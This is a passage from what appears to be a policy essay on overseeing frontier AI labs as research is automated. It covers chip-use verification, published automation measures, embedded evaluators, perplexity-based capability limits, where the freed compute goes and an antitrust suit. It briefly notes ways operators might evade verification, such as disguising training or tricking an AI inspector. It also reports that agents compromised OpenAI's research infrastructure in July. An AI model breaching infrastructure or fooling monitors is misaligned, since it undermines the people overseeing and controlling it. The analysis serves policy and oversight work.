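Random re-runs could work with fairly small samples. If 1% of a data centre's jobs broke the rules, re-running 300 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors can sample only the jobs that the owner declares, so they would also have to know that no large group of chips was missing from the records. An operator might get around the other methods by disguising training so that it draws power like ordinary use, or by tricking the AI inspector.

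None of these methods is mature, and by a generous count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. In the short run, this replacement for talent-based levers therefore depends on a few specialists. Once the technology works, it should need much less cooperation from lab researchers, because it checks chips instead of relying on people's accounts of what they did.

The institute's recommendations on openness depend on lab employees more directly. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how many research staff they employ, how often people review agents' work, and how they divide their chips between uses. They oppose making this a legal requirement and instead ask employees to press their leaders for it. Employees have less time to apply that pressure than negotiators would have for a 2030 verification agreement.

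### Published measures of automation

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this information. Anthropic publishes figures on AI-led research and the oversight of agents, and proposes that labs also report how they allocate computing power. This would help outsiders judge whether a lab is short of chips, and therefore whether it could withstand losing staff. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement.

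Measures like these are useful only if someone has agreed what to do when they reach a certain level. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose one such level in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, developed at a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A lab reaches it when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. At that point, they argue, the lab's staff should still thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and the lab should already be able to detect agents that misuse its chips.

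OpenAI may already be near that level, since its median survey respondent would have given up 40% of teammates rather than go back to an older model. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a lab that started then would not be ready before spring 2027.

Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' figures. Fist and colleagues note that in August Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested faster progress, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up. Epoch can test only the models it can access, and a lab may use its best models internally for months. An employee who knew the published numbers were wrong could correct them, but accurate numbers alone don't make anyone slow down, so published measures mostly help other levers work.

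### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could replace some of the witnesses that labs lose as they automate. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measures. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants legislation to require something similar. His other principles for a law cover risk assessment, testing and audits, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the whole frontier.

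If labs adopt embedded evaluators to attract researchers, they could drop them once agents do the research, so it matters a great deal whether a law requires the evaluators' access. Amodei's account of how voluntary safety practices spread relies on competition for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says that after a few candidates do this, rivals become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A more basic problem is that a lab that hardly hires anyone has little reason to care what candidates prefer.

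Evaluators still need the researchers' help. METR relied on interviews with Anthropic staff as well as internal data, and even an evaluator with full access to a large lab's files needs someone to explain which ones matter. If staff no longer understand the agents' work, they can't explain it to evaluators. The lab also decides how much the public learns, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its assessment. An evaluator with a legal right of access could report to a regulator without asking the lab first.

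### Limits on what models can do

A limit on models would apply no matter how few people built them. In November Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal on the 23rd in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosening the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

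OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Pre-training teaches a model to guess the next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

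Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss figures over time and offered to work on shared measures. Labs rarely share such figures. Kaplan wrote that loss is a good research tool, but that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Pre-training loss does not reflect that later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab that had reached the limit could stop improving its pre-training and use the chips for reinforcement learning.

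OpenAI's proposal also includes no way to enforce its limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A computer can measure a model's perplexity without help from researchers, but only if the lab hands over the right model, and employees might be the only people who know a better one exists. People would also have to judge whether a lab can still monitor its models well enough to go beyond the next limit, and a lab that had lost its independent-minded staff would judge this poorly.

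### Where the freed chips went

Even when everyone obeys controls on models and chips, the restricted activity can move elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

The published percentages imply that the total number of chips fell by only about 2%. Astra's allocation fell by 59.2%, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, an increase equal to 85% of Astra's loss. The other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra (0.85 × 0.592/0.172). Astra therefore had about a quarter of the total, and 15% of its loss was not offset.

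The restriction still achieved OpenAI's aim of handling one possibly dangerous model more carefully. But it would have been a poor way to slow the company's research if the replacement work was useful. The figures cover only one week and don't show how much the other experiments achieved. OpenAI concluded that talks about the pace of AI should cover what happens to chips that new controls free up.

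OpenAI had reduced its training more sharply in July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service its training ran on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell steeply while teams adapted. When a control covers something every project uses, researchers can't avoid it by moving their work elsewhere within the company. A government that wanted to slow research as a whole would have to limit a lab's total research computing, or specify where the freed chips may go, as Fist and colleagues suggest. If one country did this alone, some of the work could move abroad.

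### The antitrust suit

Labs that try to slow down together also face a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They argue that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

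The subscribers must show that the companies agreed on something, since rivals can hold the same opinion without breaking the law. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The July statement was a request of that kind, so it is probably safer than a private pact to train smaller models would be. The legal risk of capability limits falls between the two. Kaplan describes them as something each lab would adopt individually, but the more closely labs discuss the level and timing, the more their conduct resembles an agreement.

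Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If Congress set the limits itself, labs could comply without making any agreement with their rivals.
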